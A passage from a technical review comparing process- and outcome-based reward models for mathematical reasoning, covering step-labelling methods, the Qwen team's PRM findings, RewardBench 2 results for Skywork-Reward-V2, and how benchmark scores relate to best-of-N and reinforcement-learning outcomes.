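*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of label on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model helped choose one. The chosen answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with an outcome reward model and 14.1% with a process reward model. Among chosen solutions that reached the right answer, human raters found a wrong step in 4.4% with the outcome model, 3.5% with the process model and 11.4% with majority voting. The gap between 4.4% and 3.5% could easily be noise.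 Counting only errors that both raters saw gives 0.6% for the outcome model and 0.5% for the process model, while counting every error that either saw gives 8.3% and 6.5%. The process model also started from the outcome model's weights, which would make the two more alike.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with the harder MATH problems, a model based on GPT-4 and far more step labels. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, their process reward model chose one with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and their outcome reward model did so for 72.4%. On recent school and competition exams that the models could not have seen in training, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

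The two OpenAI models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process model as a labeller and gave each small model the same solutions with different labels. Models trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large model also worked better than final-answer checks, which miss faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues think scale explains why their results disagree with DeepMind's. In the OpenAI data, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

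### Three ways to label a step

Human annotators labelled the steps in PRM800K, the dataset behind the OpenAI result. They gave about 800,000 labels to steps in 75,000 solutions, marking each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, since a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. Most of the solutions they saw were chosen because they were wrong but the current reward model rated them highly, which meant the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In the small-scale experiments, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

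Monte Carlo estimation labels steps without annotators. A language model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the label depends on how many continuations reach the known answer. A "soft" label is the fraction that succeed, while a "hard" label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. Math-Shepherd used this method to label its training data.

The remaining option is to use a large general language model as a judge. It reads the problem and the solution, checks each paragraph in turn and stops at the first error it finds. The judge doesn't need the final answer, but the accuracy of its labels is limited by its mathematical ability.

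### A wrong step with a good label

Monte Carlo labels go wrong when later attempts recover from a mistake. Take the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 again, with the incorrect first step 3x − 2 = 2x + 5. Suppose a language model continues from that line eight times. In five continuations it builds on the line and gets x = 7. In the other three it checks the line against the problem, expands the bracket again and gets the correct answer, x = 11. The soft label for the step is then 3/8 and the hard label is 1, although a human annotator would have marked the step wrong.

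If each continuation independently succeeds with probability r, the chance of a hard label of 1 after eight continuations is

P(label = 1) = 1 − (1 − r)^8

With eight continuations, a wrong step from which the model recovers only a tenth of the time has a 57% chance of counting as correct. With 32 continuations the chance rises to 97%, so more sampling makes this error more common. The opposite error affected the Mistral-based labels. With eight continuations, a valid step from which the model succeeds only a tenth of the time has a 43% chance of counting as wrong.

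Both errors come from judging whether the solution will reach the right answer instead of whether the step is correct. Researchers call a model that predicts future success a value model. Squaring both sides, for instance, is a valid step, but it introduces a false second solution, x = 0.2, so more continuations will reach a wrong answer. A perfect process reward model would still score the step as correct, while a good value model would lower its estimate of success.

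The choice between the two depends on the use. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that a search through unfinished solutions needs a value model, because an ordinary reward model may not account for whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Checking whether finished working is sound requires the judgement of correctness. Annotators' instructions can mix the two. Uesato and colleagues, for example, told annotators to flag a step if it was false or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the answer.

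### The Qwen team's comparison

The Qwen team at Alibaba first trained a process reward model on Monte Carlo labels, but the results disappointed them. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) then compared the three sources of labels, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model each time.

They used two tests. One was best-of-8 on the seven mathematics datasets that the AceMath team had also used, with a Qwen model writing the solutions. The other was ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), ProcessBench has 3,400 cases, mostly from competition and olympiad problems, and people marked where the errors are. It counts false calculations, invalid deductions and misused concepts as errors.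 *ProcessBench* limits the task to the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench (F1) | First errors found on Omni-MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 4.0 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.1 |
| Language-model judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 22.3 |
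| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 29.8 |

The three higher-scoring models rank in opposite orders on error finding and best-of-8 selection. The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, despite having the smallest dataset, but it chose slightly worse answers than the model trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels. The best-of-8 differences are small, though, and all four models scored below majority voting, which reached 66.2%.

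The comparison between Monte Carlo and the judge is the cleanest because both labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The model trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels did better on GSM8K (an F1 of 74.0 to 60.9) but worse on all the harder benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, it reported an error in 59% of the correct solutions and located the first error in only 13% of the flawed ones. That many false alarms would be expected if the language model had often failed to finish hard problems from valid steps.

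Some of the human labels' 10-point lead over the judge may come from how PRM800K was built. It contains different solutions, which OpenAI had selected for being persuasive and wrong, and its annotators used nearly the same "find the first error" convention as ProcessBench. The result still generalises beyond the MATH problems that make up PRM800K, as the model trained on it did best on the two olympiad-level sets.

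### The consensus filter

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues labelled every solution twice, once by Monte Carlo and once with a judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct). They kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found no error. In the example above, Monte Carlo accepts the careless expansion and the judge should reject it, so the solution would drop out of the training set.

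The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. If the judge misses an error and the continuations still reach the right answer, both methods label the solution correct and the filter keeps it.

Hard and soft labels performed about equally on 3 million unfiltered solutions, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either right or wrong, so a soft label of 0.6 on a valid step blurs the distinction. They also tried requiring more than one of the eight continuations to succeed before calling a step correct, and results on both tests got worse as the requirement rose. Rejecting valid steps apparently did more harm than accepting some wrong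 steps that the model had recovered from.

The released models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B, are discriminative process reward models that score each step at its last token. They were trained with cross-entropy on hard labels that passed the filter.

| Model or method | Best-of-8 (%) | Best-of-64 (%) | ProcessBench (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2 | 56.3 | – |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 64.2 | 51.4 | 31.5 |
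| Skywork-o1 7B (process) | 64.8 | 53.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen 7B trained on PRM800K | 64.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 56.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 59.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (outcome) | 68.9 | 60.5 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | – | – | 61.9 |
| o1-mini as a judge | – | – | 87.9 |
| Oracle | 74.7 | 76.3 | – |

The best-of-64 column uses a different and harder mix of datasets, so its figures are not comparable with those for best-of-8.

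The new models found errors far better than earlier process reward models did, and the 7B model beat GPT-4o. Only o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did better. The gains in choosing answers were modest. The 7B model beat voting by 1.4 points when choosing among eight solutions but fell just behind it with 64. It also trailed voting slightly, 69.9% to 70.2%, when a stronger 72B model wrote the eight solutions.

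The most useful comparison for a developer is between the two 72B Qwen reward models, one of which scores each step (the process model) and the other whole solutions (the outcome model). The process model's F1 score for finding errors was about twice as high, at 78.3 against 38.9, but it did only 0.4 points better when choosing answers at N = 8. At N = 64 the outcome model led by 1.3 points. That lead depends on one small set, the 2024 AIME competition, where the outcome model chose correct answers to 11 of 30 problems and the process model to 7. Without AIME, the process model would have been about a point ahead. For a user who wants only the final answer, step labels helped very little at this size.

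None of these baselines is a general preference model, and neither Uesato and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues tested one. The closest is QwQ-32B-Preview, a general language model prompted to act as a judge. It compared the eight solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament and reached 67.6%, level with the 7B process reward model, without any reward-model training. Skywork-o1 7B offers an indirect comparison with the general models of 2024. It had beaten the best of them, InternLM2-7B, on RewardMATH, and Qwen's 7B process model beat Skywork-o1 on both of the Qwen team's tests. Qwen's model is therefore probably better than those older general models, but these results don't show by how much.

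### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Best-of-N results count a problem as solved if the chosen solution has the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can favour a worse process reward model. Suppose only one of eight attempts at the equation reaches the right answer, x = 11, and it does so through two mistakes that cancel out. A process reward model that detects the mistakes gives that attempt a low score and selects one with a wrong answer, so the problem counts as unsolved. The problem may count as solved under a worse model that misses the mistakes and selects the flawed attempt.

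The Qwen team had people check solutions in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct reached the correct answer, and found that many had flawed working, more often on harder problems. They then collected the 521 ProcessBench cases in which the answer is right but a step is wrong, and measured how often each reward model located the error. Averaged over the four datasets, Math-Shepherd located it in 13.9% of cases and the model trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Qwen's smaller model located it in 53.9% and its 72B model in 58.1%, so even the better one missed about two in five.

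Several process reward models seem to have become outcome models in practice. When a solution's overall score is the product or the minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score matters most. For Math-Shepherd, Skywork-o1 7B and two other models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, and that step usually states the answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers' habit of tuning these models for best-of-N.

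The source of the labels also affects how to combine the step scores. At every step, a model trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates the chance that the solution will eventually succeed, so multiplying its scores counts the same risk repeatedly. If the estimate stays at 0.8 through five steps, the product is 0.33, although the model still gives the solution a 0.8 chance. The Qwen team found that these models generally chose solutions better when only the last score was used, while models trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or the minimum.

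Best-of-N can still be a fair test for someone who will use the reward model only to pick final answers. These findings matter more when a person will read the reasoning, or when a developer plans to reward the steps in training, which Zhang and colleagues did not explore.

### What the models respond to

Doing well on either test does not show what a reward model bases its scores on. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four trace-trained reward models by deleting the question from the input or replacing it with one from another problem. Each model then chose among eight solutions to each problem in four mathematics datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen answers.

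| Reward model | No selection | Question intact | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Skywork-o1 1.5B, process | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork-o1 7B, process | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |

Without the question, the models kept about 60% to 90% of the improvement from selection. With the wrong question, three of the four kept none of it, and the two Llama models did worse than no selection. The outcome model and the process models behaved alike, so step labels had not fixed the problem.

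Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is consistent, not whether the solution follows from the question. That may overstate the case. Worked solutions usually repeat the given numbers, and one that begins by copying out 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 contains the whole problem, so a competent mathematician could grade it without seeing the question. The models' scores also changed sharply when the researchers changed the numbers in the question, especially on GSM8K, so the models do compare the question with the solution when they have both.

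Checking a solution for consistency can still miss errors. If a solver misreads the bracket as (x + 2) and makes no other mistake, the working is coherent, and the only evidence of the error is one mismatch with the question. A model that relies mostly on internal coherence may give that mismatch too little weight.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, removed parts of the solution instead. They trained step-level reward models on pairs of steps, ranked by how often continuations from each step succeeded. They then used the models to choose the best of five candidates for each step of a solution by Llama-3-8B. The accuracies below are for reward models built on DeepSeek-Math-7B.

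| What the reward model reads | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5 | 31.2 |
| All text and equations | 86.2 | 38.6 |
| Equations only | 85.8 | 39.6 |
| Newest equation only | 82.1 | 37.5 |
| All earlier text and equations, plus the next idea in words | 79.4 | 31.0 |

Deleting every word of explanation made almost no difference. The model did worse when given only the newest equation, which indicates that it also used the connection between equations, at least on GSM8K. It was nearly useless at judging a plan written in words before the calculation appeared. Part of that failure is unavoidable, because a sensible plan can still be followed by a calculation error. But the result suggests caution about using such models on proofs, where much of the logic is in the prose. Neither this experiment nor the one by Xu and colleagues included a general preference model, so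 we can't tell from them whether trace training makes a reward model more or less dependent on surface consistency.

### Too much credit for wrong steps

Step-labelled data tends to contain more correct steps than wrong ones, because most steps in a failed solution are correct. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on such data with cross-entropy makes reward models too likely to accept wrong steps. On PRMBench, a test of individual steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones.

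Their explanation of why this matters uses a simplified best-of-N. Suppose the reward model only says yes or no to a whole solution, accepts every correct one, and accepts a wrong one with probability α. If the policy is right with probability p, then as N grows the accuracy of the chosen solution approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the limit is 0.46, and drawing more samples won't raise it. Lowering α to 0.2 raises the limit to 0.68. Rejecting correct solutions is less harmful in this model because more samples make up for it. Real reward models give graded scores and can still rank the solutions they accept, so the limit is less rigid in practice. The 69% is also a rate for steps, not whole solutions, so it can't simply replace α.

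To make the Qwen model stricter, Agrawal and colleagues trained it further on pairs of candidate next steps for the same partial solution, using the Bradley-Terry loss. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. They made many more by taking a later step from the same solution and labelling it wrong because it came too early. The share of wrong steps that the model accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps that it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The Bradley-Terry loss alone, on a smaller set of pairs, lowered the share of wrong steps accepted only to 61.1%, and the extra data with the ordinary loss lowered it only to 67.0%.

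Part of this change may reflect greater strictness rather than better judgement. On ProcessBench, the new model found more errors but raised more false alarms, and its average F1 stayed at about 72 to 73. The made-up pairs could contribute to the false alarms, since many of the steps they label wrong are true statements in the wrong place. The paper does report better results in best-of-N and step-by-step search, including with solutions from a Llama model that the reward model hadn't trained on. Its baselines are other process reward models.

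### Combining step and outcome labels

PRM800K's convention of stopping at the first error has another drawback. Newer reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it, and a reward model that has never seen labels after an error has little chance to learn what a repair looks like. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore had their model predict two probabilities for each step. The break probability b is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was sound until then, and the repair probability c is the chance that it fixes reasoning that was not. If v is the probability that the solution is sound so far, then

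v(after) = v(before) × (1 − b) + (1 − v(before)) × c

A solution starts at v = 1. If the careless expansion of the bracket has b = 0.9, v falls to 0.1. If the next step continues from the false line, with b and c both 0.05, v rises only to 0.14. If the solver then corrects the expansion in a step with b = 0.05 and c = 0.9, v recovers to 0.91. The score is high again because the derivation is now sound, even though the old mistake is still in the text.

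Because the steps are chained, labels on final answers can also supplement step labels, which are harder to collect. A final-answer label applies to the last v, which depends on every earlier break and repair, so training adjusts those too. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many solutions with outcome labels from AceMath's dataset. They then trained versions of their 4-billion-parameter model without one kind of label.

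| Training labels | Best-of-N (%) | Step-by-step search (%) | ProcessBench (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| Both, with repair switched off | 73.6 | 68.9 | 64.5 |

The best-of-N column averages results on MATH500 over six policies and values of N from 8 to 128, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 74.1% there. Outcome labels alone were enough to choose among finished answers, which agrees with the near-tie between Qwen's two 72B models. Step labels were worth collecting for finding errors, and the two kinds of label together did better than either alone. Qwen's larger 7B model, with far more step labels, remains ahead on ProcessBench at 73.5. Gan and colleagues compared their model with other trace-trained reward models but not with any general preference model.

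Developers can also create step labels by inserting errors into correct reasoning. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) started with logical derivations that a symbolic prover had verified. They inserted an error at a chosen step and recomputed everything after it, so they knew exactly where the first error was. Training on 20,000 of these derivations helped a Llama model choose better answers to logic questions, but it transferred poorly to the mistakes that models make in mathematics, raising the model's ProcessBench score only from 4.1 to 19.2.

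A September 2026 result weakens the case for step labels even in finding errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter generative reward model, which reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, using only labels on whole solutions. The model reached an F1 of 85.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for Qwen's 72B process reward model and 87.9 for o1-mini. The outcome-only model by Gan and colleagues, which has the same number of parameters and also comes from the Qwen3 family, scored 56.2. The two outcome-only models also differ in training data and method, but the paper attributes its gain to the written reasoning. A model that writes out its checks has to go through the steps to judge the whole solution, and reinforcement learning can then favour the checks that lead to correct verdicts.

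## Newer general reward models: RewardBench 2

The general models that did badly on RewardMATH date from 2024, and the studies of step labels mostly left general models out. The case for using a published general model rests on newer ones, especially Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight models that Skywork AI released in July 2025. The main 8-billion-parameter version picks the correct solution out of four on 77.6% of the mathematics problems in the RewardBench 2 test, compared with 62.8% for its 2024 predecessor. How strongly this supports training on general preferences depends on how much mathematics the newer model's training data contained.

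### A test built on unseen questions

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first RewardBench, on which a reward model could pick the right answer from style alone. Most earlier tests of reward models reuse prompts from sets such as MATH, which developers also use to train and evaluate language models. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 instead come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts with twenty common evaluations and found no overlap.

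RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Mathematics has 183, and the others cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In every domain except the last, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

The mathematics problems run from middle-school geometry and physics to college chemistry and calculus. Eight language models wrote five solutions to each problem, and the most common answer served as a provisional reference. A small language model then graded the solutions against it. Because such grading often fails on differences in rounding or units, the team checked every mathematics item by hand. One problem gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind it is. The right solution calls it acute and scalene, while a wrong one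 claims that 80° is greater than 90°. Right and wrong solutions come from the same pool of models, so authorship is a much weaker clue to correctness than it was in the first RewardBench.

### The mathematics scores

The table combines results from Malik and colleagues with one from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu and colleagues. All of them date from 2025.

| Model | Kind | Mathematics (%) | All six domains (%) |
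|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge | 89.8 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | prompted judge | 85.2 | 77.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, experimental 40M version | general | 83.1 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | general | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted judge | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| INF-ORM 70B | general | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (2024) | general | 62.8 | 73.1 |

With only 183 problems, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. The new Skywork model's lead over its predecessor, 142 problems to 115, is too large to be due to chance, but its lead over Claude Opus 4 could be.

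Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on mathematics without any training as a reward model, which again suggests that skill at solving problems carries over to judging solutions. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because Malik and colleagues reported each judge's better result from two prompts, one of which showed all four solutions together, while a discriminative reward model scores each solution alone. Discriminative models are also far cheaper to run, which matters when scoring millions of answers.

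The newer Skywork model is also much less swayed by style than its predecessor. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, pairs responses that differ in a small point of substance. In its "normal" condition the two match in style, and in its "hard" condition the wrong response is better presented. From the normal to the hard condition, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49.3% for an updated version of the 2024 model, but only from 95.0% to 86.5% for the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2. These figures are averages over chat, mathematics, code and safety.

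On JudgeBench, which pairs right and wrong answers to difficult problems, the 8B model scored 89.3% in mathematics, compared with 87.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort setting. The published percentages fit a set of 56 pairs, so the 8B model probably led by a single pair. o3-mini was well ahead on the other reasoning tasks (89.8% to 75.5%) and on coding (100% to 78.6%).

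These are the strongest results for a general reward model small enough to run with little compute. Malik and colleagues don't list AceMath's reward models or Qwen's process reward models among the leading models, so the scores don't show whether a model trained on reasoning traces would have done better.

### What went into Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork AI trained the released models on 26 million preference pairs selected from its pool of 40 million. If mathematics makes up 7.5% of the selected pairs, as it does of the pool, the models learned from about 2 million mathematics pairs, about 65 times as many as their predecessor. For comparison, AceMath's entire training set has 2.1 million solutions. The gain on mathematics is therefore poor evidence that learning to judge chat makes a model better at judging proofs or calculations.

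Many of the labels also resemble correctness labels. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 75% of the pairs are objective, meaning that one response is better as a matter of fact. Their annotators could consult specialised mathematics models. Language models also marked each response to an objective question as correct or incorrect before a person decided. The team found language models more reliable than its annotators on mathematics and code, since few annotators were experts in every kind of problem.

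Only a small part of the data received that treatment. For the rest, the team kept a pair's existing label if their current reward model agreed with it. Otherwise, they used language models to choose the label, giving them similar human-checked pairs as examples. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, then helped filter the results. The team also trained the experimental version in the table on rejected pairs with their labels reversed, and it got ten more of the 183 mathematics problems right.

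Checking the labels clearly improved scores in a smaller experiment. An initial model averaged 71.0 across the team's tests. Data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. The average rose to 72.1 when annotators also had notes on what a good response to each prompt should contain, and to 74.2 when they used search engines and language models to check the facts.

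Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of nearly 40 public preference datasets, which is close to the comparison missing from *AceMath*. The relevant test is PPE Correctness, where reward models judge answers to mathematics, coding, science and other checkable questions. UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, gave the best result at 64.4%, while Math-Step-DPO-10K, which contains mathematics steps, gave 58.2%. The general mixture with the best average over all the tests gave 61.4%. Combining all the datasets gave 63.3%, less than UltraInteract alone, so simply adding data did not help. Subject matter changed the result by only a few points among these datasets. The much larger gain came with Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, which was trained on plentiful, carefully filtered data and scored 83.4%.

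### Learning from mathematical text without labels

A reward model can learn something about mathematics without any judgements of quality. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical web pages into passages and split each passage in two. They used the first half as the prompt, the true second half as the chosen response, and the second halves of the other passages in the batch as rejected responses. With 32 passages in a batch, each prompt has 31 rejected responses. Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

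A reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B gained up to 16.1 points on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 after training on at most 11 million tokens of such text. It also gained 5.4 points on safety, although the text was about mathematics. When the team split the text at sentence boundaries, the mathematics gain was only 4.6 points. Splitting this way discarded many passages and left batches with text from unrelated pages, whose continuations are easy to reject by topic, whereas telling apart passages from the same page requires attention to finer details.

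The 16.1 points are a peak gain over the same model before any reward training. The resulting model is still weak, averaging 36.2% on RewardBench 2 compared with 74.7% for the Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size. A larger version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reaches 57.0%. Fan and colleagues also found the Skywork models better at choosing among sampled answers in most settings. A model trained on web text learns which continuation fits, but a wrong solution can fit its problem very well, so labels still matter.

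### The choice of starting model

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models from different starting models and preference data. One dataset, from the Tulu 3 project, has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The other is the 80,000-pair set behind the first Skywork-Reward. For each combination of starting model and dataset, the table gives the mathematics score of the model with the highest average over all six domains. Tulu 3 8B SFT is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on example answers.

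| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 64.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 62.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 69.9 |

With both datasets, the Qwen-based model beats the Tulu-based one by 13.7 points, or 25 problems. It also scores higher than a model ten times its size, though by less than the margin of error. Changing the data makes less difference, at most about 7 points for any one starting model. Malik and colleagues point out that Qwen models are strong at mathematics, which fits the correlation between solving problems and judging answers in *Confidence as a Reward*. Both datasets are general mixtures, so the experiment can't measure how much labelled reasoning traces would add.

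The Skywork-Reward-V2 family shows the same effect in small models. Its 0.6B version, built on Qwen3, scores 71.6% on mathematics, while its 1B version, built on Llama 3.2 and trained on the same data, scores 59.6%. At 8 billion parameters, the Qwen and Llama versions score about the same, at 77.0% and 77.6%. For a developer who needs a small reward model for mathematics, the starting model may matter more than which published preference dataset they use.

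### From test scores to best-of-N

To check whether higher scores on RewardBench 2 lead to better answers, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations, then had 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the average accuracy of their choices. Scores on the mathematics part predicted accuracy especially well on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH and the coding set HumanEval+. The factual part had the highest correlation overall. Correlations were weakest for IFEval, which tests instruction following, and PopQA, which tests factual recall.

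The correlation depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak one because stronger policies gave so many correct answers that the choice hardly mattered. The 113 models also span a wide range of quality, so the correlation could be high even if small differences among the best models predict little. RewardBench 2 is therefore a good way to rule out poor models for best-of-N. A developer choosing between two strong models should also test them on answers from the policy whose outputs they will score.

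Users can prefer different correct solutions to the same problem. *RMGAP*, by Zhou and Li (2026), tests whether reward models account for such preferences. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differ in qualities such as formality, length and technicality. Zhou and Li then paired each response with a prompt for which it is the best of the four. For the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, for example, one prompt might ask for a terse derivation and another for a friendly explanation for a beginner. They checked that the mathematics and code in all four responses were correct, so a reward model can succeed only by matching the response to the prompt.

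Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best discriminative model, chose the intended response 49.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It scored 56.1% on chat but 42.0% on reasoning. Reasoning was the hardest domain for discriminative models, but generative models did worse on writing. Zhou and Li suggest that derivations and code leave less room for variation in style, which makes the four responses harder to tell apart. The reasoning scores don't measure whether these models can recognise an error, but they matter to a developer whose users want a particular kind of explanation, which a model would not learn to recognise from correctness labels alone.

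The same test also shows a weakness of prompted judges, whose rankings often change when the prompt is paraphrased. Zhou and Li gave each model three paraphrases of every prompt. The Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three paraphrases in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four responses at once, was just as accurate but gave the same order in only 16% of cases.

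### A high score can mislead in reinforcement learning

Test scores are much less closely related to results when the reward model's scores are used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1% on nine evaluations before PPO.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
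|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu models, trained on Tulu data or both datasets | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 2 built on Tulu SFT, trained on Skywork data only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest test scores and chose the best answers in best-of-16, but training with them barely improved the policy. The nine reward models in the first row produced almost identical policies, although their test scores differed by 19 points. Once a reward model built on the right starting point was reasonably good, higher test scores led to almost no further improvement in the policy.

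The mismatch in the third row is narrower than one between model families, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a Llama base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer, so they did not test a true change of family. They also found that reward models tend to give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on. This may be part of the explanation, since it could draw the policy towards another model's style, but they did not test it.

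Other experiments show that a reward model can work even if it comes from a different model family than the policy. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy that initially averaged 33.2 on four chat evaluations. Training with the Qwen-based 4B Skywork-Reward-V2 raised the average to 38.2, and training with the Llama-based 8B version raised it to 40.9. An older Skywork model based on Llama lowered the average to 31.6, while one based on Google's Gemma raised it to 34.4.

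Fan and colleagues report a similar result in mathematics. They trained two Llama policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. Their web-text model and its untrained control are both built on Qwen. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Reward model | MATH, 3B policy | GSM8K, 3B policy | MATH, 8B policy | GSM8K, 8B policy |
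|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Web text, Qwen 7B | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Untrained control, Qwen 7B | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |

Every reward model improved both policies, but even the control, which had no reward training, raised the smaller policy's MATH score by 13 points. Most of the improvement in that column therefore can't come from good judgement of mathematics, and some may come from simpler changes such as a more regular answer format. The web-text model raised the score by 2.1 points more than the control did, and the best Skywork model by 4.0 points more. The 3B Skywork model did better than the 8B one on MATH with both policies, although it scores 8 points lower on the mathematics part of RewardBench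 2.

For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model with the recipe of a high-scoring one instead of using the published model. This weakens one of the main arguments for a general model, that someone else has already paid for the training. If a developer has to train a reward model from the same model lineage as the policy anyway, the extra cost of using reasoning traces is mainly the cost of labeling them.

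### Accuracy and the spread of scores

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking, because a reward model that ranks every answer correctly selects the best of the N samples however close their scores are. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) over the answers the policy writes.

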